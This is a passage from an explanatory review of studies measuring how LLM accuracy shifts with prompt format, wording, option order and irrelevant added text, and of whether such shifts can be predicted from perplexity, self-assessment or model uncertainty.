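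Sclar and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which tasks have a large spread, but found nothing reliable. Across all models, average prompt length correlated with spread at 0.23 under one scoring method and −0.02 under the other. The model's hidden state, the list of numbers by which one of its layers represents the text processed so far, was somewhat more informative. Given LLaMA-2-7B's hidden state just before it answered, a simple classifier identified the prompt's format, out of ten, with at least 98% accuracy on every task. When the classifier was given only a two-number summary of the hidden state, its accuracy correlated with the task's spread at 0.42 to 0.56. That accuracy is a moderate indicator of how sensitive a task is to format, but it doesn't identify the better format.

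### Formats that lie between two others

Even without reliable features, a developer could predict scores if the space of formats were smooth, with scores changing gradually from one format to the next. Suppose format 1 has a colon and capital labels, format 2 has a dash and capital labels, and format 3 has a dash and lower-case labels. Format 2 is one change away from each of the others. In a smooth space, its accuracy should usually lie between theirs, so that the scores rise at both steps or fall at both steps. Such a sequence is called monotone.

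Sclar and colleagues tested 300 such triples on each of 24 tasks, with 250 questions per format. The scores were monotone in 32.4% of triples for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three different numbers in random order would be monotone 33.3% of the time, since two of the six possible orders are monotone. Knowing that a format lay between two others therefore did not help predict whether its score fell between theirs.

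If each change had a fixed effect, independent of the others and as likely to help as to hurt, two changes to different features would move the score in the same direction about half the time. The observed share was only a third. But some of the triples may have changed the same feature twice, which would lower the expected share. Chance errors on 250 questions would also lower it, as would ties, which did not count as monotone. The test is good evidence against a smooth space, but weaker evidence that every feature's effect depends on all the others.

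A format's score therefore can't be interpolated from the scores of the formats on either side of it. If the old format scores 70% and the new one 74%, a half-converted prompt may well score below 70% or above 74%. The test recorded only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. In a separate test of single changes on all 53 tasks, 24% of changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when scoring used the start of the reply, and 11% did when it used option probabilities. Most single changes thus had a fairly small effect. A neighbouring format's score is a reasonable first guess, but it gives little idea of whether a change will help or hurt.

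Improving a prompt step by step is also less dependable. Suppose a format scores 70%, changing only the separator gives 68%, and changing only the capitals gives 69%. A developer who keeps only improvements will stop at 70%, even if making both changes would give 75%. Sclar and colleagues concluded that moving from one format to a neighbouring one may not work well as a search method, so FormatSpread treats every format separately.

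That conclusion may not extend to edits that alter more than the layout. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a space of prompts with many separate peaks, where accepting only improvements may also be a poor strategy. Yet an evolutionary search, which makes new prompts by altering the better ones found so far, outperformed random sampling on two classification tasks when each method sampled 1,000 prompts. This result would be unlikely unless altered versions of good prompts tended to be better than randomly chosen ones.

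### Combining changes

Real prompts often differ in several ways at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions changed by two edits, one applied after the other. Most pairs of edits did more harm than either edit alone, and some lowered accuracy by about 45%. The second edit rarely offset the damage from the first.

The order of the two edits also mattered, because it can affect the final text. If software adds typos first and then merges words, it merges misspelled words, while in the reverse order it puts typos into the merged words. Knowing which edits a prompt contains and what each does alone is therefore not enough to predict its score. Each combination was run only once, so chance may account for some of the differences, but probably not for drops as large as 45%.

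Romanou and colleagues also varied the amount of a single kind of edit, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, so measurements with few and many typos would give a sensible estimate for a moderate number. Padding with spaces or blank lines caused small, irregular changes, and large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. Interpolation can therefore work for the amount of one kind of edit, even though it fails between formats.

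### Newer models and larger datasets

The largest spreads from 2023 are a poor guide to recent commercial models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied the same format features as FormatSpread. Across ten tasks, the spread averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points, so a low average doesn't make it safe to skip testing on a specific task.

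*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* changed only the character between solved examples, such as a comma, a line break or a "#", and found that MMLU scores could vary by 23% in either direction and that larger models were no steadier. Its main results are for the open Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so they don't directly contradict the low averages for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but they suggest that size alone doesn't explain those averages.

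*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) studies combinations of choices on a much larger scale, using a public dataset of 250 million model outputs released with the paper. It takes 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and varies five things: the option markers (6 kinds), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), the wording of the instructions (13), and whether the prompt contains solved examples (2). Together, these give 6,552 versions of every question. Producing the answers took about 5,000 hours on graphics processors and would have cost more than $25,000 on a commercial cloud service, although the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

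In *DOVE*, accuracy often varied by more than 10 points across versions of a prompt. In the most extreme case, the open model OLMo scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. This range probably overstates the effect of formatting. Some of the option orders always put the correct answer first or always last, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% under one and 0% under the other. A developer can't choose such an order without already knowing the answers.

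*DOVE* also provides evidence that the space has some usable structure. Habba and colleagues simulated a developer who has to choose a prompt using only a limited sample of results. One strategy was to take the prompt with the highest observed score. Another was to choose each feature separately. For example, the developer would average the results for each option marker across all the other features and keep the best marker, then do the same for the separator and each remaining feature. Choosing features separately worked better, and taking the highest-scoring prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of results. A linear regression, which predicts accuracy by adding up a separate effect for each feature, did about as well as choosing features separately.

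This fits with the FormatSpread results better than it first appears to. The highest of many scores from a small sample is likely to be a lucky one. Averaging over many prompts cancels much of this luck, along with effects that depend on particular combinations of features, so it can reveal a small, steady preference that comparing two neighbouring formats would miss. But part of the advantage may come from the order of the options, if the strategies could also put the correct answer first. Choosing each feature separately can also produce a combination that was not in the sample, and the averages can't rule out that this combination does badly.

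## Predicting changes from the text of the prompt

Searching for a good format takes thousands of model answers, usually to questions with known solutions. Predicting which of two prompts will work better from their text alone would take much less work. Researchers have tried to do this by measuring how familiar the wording is, analyzing grammar and vocabulary, training classifiers, and asking the model itself.

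### Familiar wording

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that prompts work better when their wording is more familiar to the model. Searching the training text for each prompt is rarely practical, and of 108 prompts for one task, only nine appeared word for word in the training text of OPT, an open model from Meta. Gonen and colleagues therefore used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* after processing the tokens before it, then

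perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*).

A three-token text whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10, as if each token had been one of ten equally likely choices. Familiar text has low perplexity. Calculating perplexity requires running the prompt through the model, but not generating an answer or knowing the correct one.

For each of nine tasks, Gonen and colleagues used automatic paraphrasing to expand a few handwritten prompts into roughly 100 to 180. They tested these on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, another open model, and averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs. The rule worked best for sorting news articles by topic. With the largest OPT model, "What is this piece of news regarding?" gave an accuracy of 40.9% and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" gave 71.2%. Across all the prompts for this task, perplexity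 correlated with accuracy at −0.77, so more familiar prompts tended to do better.

For the same model, the correlation on the other six classification tasks ranged from −0.51 to 0.18, and on two of them prompts with higher perplexity did slightly better. On word translation, part of the effect came from quotation marks. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results, and the correlation among these prompts alone was between −0.28 and −0.38, compared with about −0.45 among all prompts.

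Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity gave higher average accuracy than the handwritten prompts, by 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with Bloom. Results on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5. The 12.5-point loss came from Bloom on the news task, even though perplexity and accuracy had a clear negative correlation there (−0.44). A correlation across a hundred prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the few with the lowest perplexity will be accurate.

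Perplexity also leaves much of the difference between models' most accurate prompts unexplained. On the classification tasks, OPT and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

### Grammar and word choice

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested more tightly controlled changes. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, in sets whose prompts differed in only one linguistic property. For example, they turned "Do you find this movie review positive?" into a statement or an order, put it in the past tense or the passive, added "might" or "must", or replaced "review" with "appraisal". They ran the prompts on six datasets, using five models with up to 30 billion parameters.

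The closest thing to a rule in the study is that questions and orders generally worked better than statements, but there were large exceptions. With the smallest OPT model, questions beat statements 88.0% to 65.0% on SST-2, which consists of short film-review excerpts. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, the same statements beat the same questions 71.9% to 58.4%. For a version of this model trained to follow instructions, the best prompt on IMDB was a statement, "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." It scored 97.6% on IMDB but barely beat chance on SST-2.

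Changing a single word could affect accuracy as much as changing the grammar. Among seven verbs, including "can", "might" and "must", "must" gave the 30-billion-parameter OPT its highest accuracy on SST-2, 17 points above "might". For LLaMA 30B, "must" was the worst of the seven. These verbs arguably change what the prompt asks, but that would not explain why the same verb was best for one model and worst for the other.

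Common words had no general advantage over rare ones. One model was trained on instructions that mostly used the word "review", yet it scored higher on IMDB with "appraisal" (92.9%) than with "review" (88.8%). Prompt length and the number of meanings a word has did not predict accuracy across tasks either.

Leidinger and colleagues also found no general advantage for low perplexity. They measured the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy for five models on each of six datasets. Of the 30 correlations, 15 were positive and 15 negative, and they ranged from −0.59 to 0.49. Both studies tested OPT 30B on IMDB. Gonen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22, which goes against their hypothesis, but Leidinger and colleagues found −0.37, which supports it. The direction of the effect seems to depend on which prompts are compared, and a developer can't know it without running them.

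Both studies scored answers by the probabilities of the options, which can exaggerate such differences, but knowing this does not provide a rule for predicting them. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), which tested questions about whether an item belongs to a set, also found no common rule, because the most important prompt feature was different for every model shown.

### Technical terms and explicit instructions

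A much larger study does claim to have found words that make prompts reliable. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had a model rewrite each one in ten ways, by paraphrasing it, adding irrelevant text, changing its style, making it vaguer or adding typos. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its 11 scores. The two were closely related:

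mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

and this line accounted for 70% of the variance in the mean scores.

They call this a scaling law, but some such relation would arise in almost any set of scores near the top of a scale, because one bad answer both lowers the mean and raises the variation. If all 11 versions score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one of them drops to 30, the mean falls to about 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, earlier found a similar relation, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity to changes in the input. In both studies, a developer must run the variants to measure the variation, so neither relation predicts anything from the text alone.

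Xie and colleagues then looked for words that were unusually common in instructions with high and stable scores, and found technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". However, they compared different instructions, not different wordings of the same one. Instructions that contain "algorithm" may ask for things the model already does well.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing the words themselves. An automatic rewriter added technical terms and explicit directions to 2,000 prompts for each of six kinds of task. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell for all six. For writing code, it fell by 40% and the mean score rose from 77 to 83, but for creative writing the mean fell from 79 to 73. The rewriter also changed what the prompts asked for. In the paper's example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request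 for one particular sorting algorithm, with requirements for speed and unusual inputs. The experiment is decent evidence that more specific requests get more uniform answers, but it doesn't help in choosing between two prompts that ask for the same thing.

### PromptSET

Razavi and colleagues built PromptSET, their test of such predictions, from 11,469 questions in two datasets, TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each question has nine machine-written rewordings, which makes 114,690 prompts including the originals. The researchers had two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, answer the prompts, and labeled each prompt by whether the answer matched the one in the dataset. They kept 3,441 of the questions for testing and used the rest to train the predictors that needed training.

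They tried three kinds of predictor. In self-assessment, a model reads the prompt and judges whether it can answer correctly. A trained classifier, here based on the small language model BERT, learns from labelled prompts to sort new ones into answerable and unanswerable. Query-performance measures come from search-engine research, where they estimate from the query how good the results will be. Four of them measure how specific the query's words are, and a fifth, BERT-PE, learns from examples. The table shows the share of prompts each predictor classified correctly, with a range where the paper's two sets of results differ or the row covers several measures.

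| Predictor | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, Mistral | 50–52% | 37% |
| Self-assessment, LLaMA | 47–49% | 17% |
| Trained classifier, BERT | 66% | 53% |
| Four measures of specificity | 48–51% | 53–57% |
| Trained query-performance measure, BERT-PE | 65–66% | 71% |

LLaMA's poor accuracy has a simple cause. In the first set of results for TriviaQA, its recall was 0.98, which means that it said yes to 98% of the prompts that would get a correct answer. Its precision was 0.46, so only 46% of the prompts to which it said yes got one. Together with the accuracy, these figures are enough to work out the whole pattern. For every 1,000 prompts, it looks like this:

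| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA said yes | 444 | 525 | 969 |
| LLaMA said no | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| Total | 453 | 547 | 1,000 |

LLaMA answered yes to about 97% of prompts. Its high recall therefore shows very little skill, since a program that always answered yes would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.45. Razavi and colleagues describe self-assessment as reasonable on TriviaQA, probably because of LLaMA's F1 score of 0.624, which combines precision and recall. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.623.

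The HotpotQA results look even worse when compared with a simple baseline. By the same calculation, only about 11% of those prompts got a correct answer, so a program that always predicted a wrong answer would be right 89% of the time. Every predictor in the table falls well short of that. BERT-PE's predictions did carry some information, since 22% of the prompts it marked as answerable got a correct answer, twice the overall rate. BERT's HotpotQA results are hard to interpret because its reported precision of 0.813 and recall of 0.017 would give an F1 of about 0.03, but the paper reports 0.36.

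### Whether better self-assessment would help

Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident when predicting its own success, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

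Asking different questions can improve the forecasts. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for several ratings, including how much effort a task would take and how able they were to do it. Across 38 tasks, these two ratings usually predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence. Training can also help. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for correctly choosing, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. For Qwen3 4B on mathematics, a score for recognising both the problems to solve and those to pass on rose from 0.51 to 0.80 out of 1, and the model solved problems as well as before. Other predictors, including the one in *No Answer Needed* (2025), use the model's internal activations after it has processed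 the question.

These methods might well correct LLaMA's tendency to answer yes. But the studies tested whether models could distinguish easy tasks or questions from hard ones, not whether they could distinguish a good wording of a question from a bad one.

### Hard questions and bad wordings

PromptSET has the same limitation, because it labels each prompt separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers the easy half of the questions correctly under nine of ten wordings and the hard half under only one of ten. A predictor that predicts a correct answer for every wording of an easy question and a wrong answer for every wording of a hard one will be right 90% of the time. But it makes the same prediction for all ten wordings of a question, so it is useless for choosing between them.

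The real data show a similar tendency. When a model answered the original question correctly, it also tended to answer many of the rewordings correctly. When it failed on the original, the most common result was one correct answer among the ten prompts. BERT's 66% on TriviaQA could therefore come largely from recognising obscure subjects.

Models were more likely to answer correctly when a rewording was closer to the original. Razavi and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had seen the originals in training. But a rewording further from the original is also more likely to have changed the question, as when "city" became "geographical location" in the example about the Nile.

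A test that separates the two skills would compare wordings of the same question:

1. Run every wording many times to measure how often the model answers it correctly.
2. Find pairs of wordings of the same question with clearly different success rates.
3. Have the predictor choose the better wording in each pair, without having trained on any wording of that question.

Guessing would be right half the time, and so would a predictor that could only recognise hard questions.

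### Choosing between wordings of the same question

The year before PromptSET, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They used everyday requests to a chatbot, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked and corrected. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B's average win rate was 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst.

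Cao and colleagues showed models two wordings of the same request and asked which would lead to a better answer, presenting each pair in both orders. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT were right 50% of the time. Llama 2 70B was right 53% of the time, or 59% when the choice was between the best and worst wordings. Perplexity was no better a predictor, since within a request, less familiar wordings led to better answers about as often as to worse ones.

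These results may be somewhat too pessimistic. If each wording was tested only once, some of the "better" wordings scored higher by chance, and no predictor could have identified them. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones might judge wordings better.

Cao and colleagues did not test features such as sentence length or word choice, because the rankings of the wordings differed widely across seven models. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven random rankings would average about 0.14. A rule based on the text alone would rank the wordings the same way for every model, so it would often be wrong for some of them.

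A later study, *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026), had more success with systems that retrieve documents and then have a model write an answer from them, so that the wording also affects the search. For each of 56 queries, GPT-4o wrote 30 variants, and the predictors had to choose one before the system ran. The answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how many key facts they covered. With keyword search, the original queries scored 0.273 and the best single rewriting method scored 0.371. Choosing the variant with the rarest word for each query raised the score to 0.398, while a perfect choice would have given 0.511.

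The best predictor therefore did slightly better than using one rewriting method throughout, but missed most of the possible improvement. Its advantage may shrink on new queries, since Arabzadeh and colleagues compared a dozen predictors on the same 56 queries. Within a query, no predictor's scores had a correlation with answer quality above about 0.24. One of the weakest predictors estimated each variant's quality from its neighbours, on the assumption that similar queries perform similarly. Its scores' correlation with answer quality was 0.07 when the system used keyword search and −0.02 when it used a search method that compares meanings, which fits the earlier failure to interpolate between prompt formats.

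Many of the variants also did more than reword the original. Some added related terms, explanations or even a draft answer, which gave the search more information to use. It is probably easier to predict which additions will help a search engine than which of two equivalent questions a model will get right.

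## Predicting which questions will change from the model's uncertainty

A developer who can't tell which wording will work better may still want to predict which answers are likely to change, so they can check those answers more carefully. The obvious candidates are questions about which the model is uncertain, since a small change to the prompt can reverse the order of two nearly equal probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea most thoroughly, in their study of irrelevant text.

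### Nonsense in front of the question

Zhang and colleagues made a vocabulary of 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", excluding any that occur in English with some frequency. From these they built ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. The texts are unrelated to any question, so they don't change a question's meaning.

The questions came from four benchmarks, with up to 500 from each: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, at temperature 1. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, because more reasoning shrinks the effect without removing it.

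Some of the changed answers are to very easy questions. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9 and offered ten options. Without added text, GPT-5.4 opened its reply with the wrong option, 19, then calculated 20 and switched to the right option. With nonsense in front of the question, it opened with 19 again, but it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept its answer. Another question asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, when given the question alone, and chose the correct answer, E, when the nonsense was added.

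### Instability and worst-tail degradation

For each question *i*, let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the model's success rate with added text minus its success rate without it. For *N* questions,

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ<sub>*i*</sub>|.

This is the average size of the change, whether the text helped or hurt. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Here is an invented example with ten questions:

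| Question | Without added text | With added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 6 to 10 | 100% each | 100% each | 0 |

The gains and losses cancel, so average accuracy does not change. Instability is (60 + 20 + 40 + 30 + 10)/10 = 16 points. The worst tenth is question 1 alone, so the worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

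The next table has the real results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the noise floor.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
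| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Its average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its worst-tail degradation never exceeded 12.2 points. The largest worst-tail degradation in the study was on GPQA Diamond, where Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth of questions while its average fell by only 3.0. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest instability, 13.6 points, on the same benchmark, but its average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, so the change was clearly visible in the average. GPT-4.1's low values on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of stability, because it answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with and its accuracy could not fall much further.

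Most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of all the change. A method that reliably identified these questions in advance would therefore predict where most of the change occurs.

### Whether one disturbance predicts another

One way to look for fragile questions is to disturb the prompt once, see which answers change, and assume that other disturbances will affect the same ones. Even ten tokens of nonsense, or about three made-up words, produced noticeable instability and worst-tail degradation in both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro.

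The affected questions changed as the added text grew longer. The changes caused by adding 10 tokens and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.54 for GPT-5.5. When 10 tokens were compared with 10,000, the correlation fell to 0.08 and 0.24, respectively. A developer who tests a short addition would therefore learn little about which questions the model will answer worse with a long one.

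The kind of text mattered less. Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, random web pages, and earlier conversation turns in which GPT-5.4 had answered other questions from the same benchmark. Across the four kinds of text, the changes on individual questions had a mean correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. These figures are probably too low, because estimating the changes from repeated answers introduces chance errors. For Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, the researchers could read the probability of the right answer directly, and the mean correlation was 0.70. So for a given model, some questions are easily affected by several kinds of irrelevant text, and a test with one kind partly predicts the effects of the others if the length is similar.

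### Ambiguity and uncertainty as predictors

A method that didn't require altering the prompt would take less computation. Zhang and colleagues tested two such predictors for GPT-5.4, using all 1,690 questions from the four benchmarks.

The first factor tested was ambiguity, since added text might switch the model from one reasonable reading of a question to another. Three language models judged whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the question's score was the number of judges that flagged it. The score had practically no correlation with the size or direction of the change. As language models, the judges may have missed some ambiguities, but the result doesn't support the idea that better-written questions would be safe from such changes.

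The second predictor was the model's uncertainty when the prompt had no added text, calculated as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the 20 answers that were right. It is 0.25 when the model is right half the time, 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Its rank correlation with the squared change was high, at 0.66, but most of that correlation came from the way the two quantities were measured.

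### Why the raw correlation is too high

Part of any measured change is noise. If the added text has no effect at all, the expected square of the difference between two success rates, each measured from 20 answers, is

*p*(1 − *p*)/20 + *p*(1 − *p*)/20 = *p*(1 − *p*)/10,

or one tenth of the uncertainty. Uncertain questions will therefore show larger changes than certain ones even if nothing has happened to either.

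The raw calculation also used the same answers both to measure uncertainty and as the starting point for the change, so chance variation in those answers can raise both numbers. For example, a model might get a question right 95% of the time with or without the nonsense. If 19 of 20 answers with the nonsense are right and all 20 without it happen to be right, the measured uncertainty is zero and the change is 5 points. If only 16 of the 20 without it happen to be right, the uncertainty is 0.16 and the change is 15 points.

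To remove these effects, Zhang and colleagues set aside about a third of the answers without added text to measure uncertainty. They split the remaining answers without added text into two groups, and did the same with the answers that had added text, which gave them two independent estimates of the change. They multiplied the two estimates instead of squaring one. Chance errors in one estimate are unrelated to those in the other, so on average the product equals the true squared change. Averaged over 200 random divisions of the answers, the correlation was 0.21.

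That figure is probably somewhat too low, because small groups of answers give imprecise measurements. The researchers estimate that even a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. The observed figure is roughly half that, so the real relation is moderate.

Irrelevant text seems to push harder on uncertain questions, and not only because an equal push changes their success rates more. A push that lowers a success rate from 50% to 27% would lower one of 98% only to 95%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with log odds, a scale on which these two drops are equal, and the correlation was still 0.21. When they simulated an equal push on every question, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04.

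Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change (raw correlation −0.08), and chance errors alone are unlikely to have hidden a strong relation. The uncertainty measure partly explains this, because it gives the same value, 0.09, to a question the model gets right 90% of the time and to one it gets right 10% of the time, even though accuracy has much more room to fall on the first and to rise on the second. A developer who knows the right answers can take this into account, but that doesn't help with questions near 50%, where accuracy has about as much room to rise as to fall.

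### Whether models share their fragile questions

The fragile questions mostly differed from model to model, so developers could not share one list. Zhang and colleagues compared the changes on each question for every pair of the eight models and found a mean correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, two models' lists of the 50 most damaged questions, a tenth of the total, had about eight questions in common, while random lists would share about five.

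Noise can hide a real correlation, so the researchers also compared each model with itself by splitting its answers into halves and measuring the changes in each half. On MMLU-Pro, the two halves correlated at between 0.60 and 0.87, depending on the model, so each model's pattern is reproducible. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22.

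Two models could be fragile on the same questions and still show a correlation of zero. If their answers changed in random directions, a gain in one model would coincide with a loss in the other about as often as with a gain. The slight excess in the overlap, eight questions instead of five, is compatible with a little shared fragility of this kind.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, provide better evidence for it. They gave models seven altered versions of each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems, including rephrasings, new layouts and a Chinese translation. They measured how often a model's answers to two versions disagreed, and compared this with the share of other models that failed the original problem. The mean correlation was 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on the other, and it remained substantial among problems the model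 answered correctly. The model's average uncertainty per token of its answer was a much weaker indicator, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.24.

Answers to hard problems tend to be unstable, and the problems that are hard for different models partly overlap. A developer could therefore reasonably flag questions that other models get wrong as ones whose answers may change. But the other models' results would not help predict whether a particular prompt change will improve or worsen the answer.

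### Confidence in studies of wording and order

Earlier researchers had reported that confident answers are more stable. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked each question under 12 prompt templates and calculated the share of template pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. A model that fails a question under one of the 12 templates scores 0.17 (11 of the 66 pairs), and a model that fails under three scores 0.41 (27 of 66).

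Zhuo and colleagues compared these sensitivity scores with the confidence of three small open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They measured confidence as the probability of the most likely option, averaged over the same 12 templates. Confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest sensitivity scores, and they concluded that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence. That goes further than the evidence, because both numbers come from the same 12 prompts. A model whose preferred option changes between templates will often give its top options similar probabilities, which lowers its average confidence. A forecast has to use confidence under one prompt to predict answers under others.

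Lu and colleagues reached a similar view less directly. The models they tested were more sensitive to prompt wording when software drew each token at random from the most likely candidates than when it always chose the top one. They inferred that the possible answers to sensitive questions have similar probabilities. But random sampling also makes answers vary between runs, so such questions would look more sensitive even if wording had no effect on them.

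Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, came much closer to a real forecast. They tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and moved the options through every position in turn. They always took the most probable option as the answer, so random sampling played no part. They predicted changes from the gap in probability between the top two options in the original order. Given one question whose answer changed with the order and one whose answer did not, the first typically had the smaller gap 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The relation also held among questions that a model got wrong under every order, so the gap did not just reflect which questions the model could answer.

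Typing errors show the same pattern. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typos, and tested six open models. Even with the heavier edits, average accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. They took the questions each model first answered correctly and divided them into quarters by the gap between the model's top two answers. In most models, answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps were by far the most likely to flip from right to wrong, though the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, also had a noticeable number of flips in the next quarter.

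These relations look much stronger than the 0.21 for irrelevant text, but the studies that found them were predicting something easier. A narrow gap makes a flip in the top answer easier almost by definition, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how far a success rate would move. They also had to estimate uncertainty from only about seven answers per question, while the other two groups could read the probabilities exactly.

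The link between uncertainty and sensitivity to wording is also not universal. In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025), models predicted which party a described person would vote for. When Llama 3.1 8B was less certain, its predictions shifted more under small changes of wording, as expected, but Qwen2.5 7B's shifted less. The study measured the shift in the whole set of probabilities, which can be large without changing the top answer, so this result doesn't contradict the findings about flips. But it does mean that developers should check that the link holds for the model they are using before relying on it.

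### Using a list of uncertain questions

For a multiple-choice or classification task, the simplest method is to rank questions by the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, smallest first. If the service does not provide probabilities, the developer can repeat the current prompt and rank questions by how often the answers disagree. The *p*(1 − *p*) measure requires known right answers, so it suits a test set better than live use. Questions near the top of the list are good candidates for more runs, rewordings or human review.

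*Maya a1* (2026) reports figures that show how much such a list might catch. Laya, a model that picks an option without generating text, answered 951 questions with the options in several orders. The table sorts the questions by Laya's confidence, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Confidence | Questions | Answer changed | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 317 | 171 | 70% |
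| Middle third | 317 | 50 | 20% |
| Highest third | 317 | 24 | 10% |

Checking the least confident third of questions would have found 70% of the unstable ones, but 146 of the checks would have been on stable questions. It would have missed 74 unstable questions, 24 of them in the most confident third. Even among the most confident fifth, 2.6% changed. These figures probably overstate slightly how well confidence predicts changes, since the confidence scores are averages over the same orders that produced the changes.

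How many questions to list as uncertain depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's results conflicted across rewordings for 8% of competition mathematics problems but 30% of obscure factual questions. A list of the most uncertain tenth could in principle include all the conflicting mathematics problems, but not all the conflicting factual questions. A cut-off chosen on clean prompts may also stop working on messy ones. Yu and colleagues found that when Qwen3 14B gave its answer a probability between 40% and 50%, it was right 51% of the time on the original French questions and 34% of the time on the heavily edited ones.

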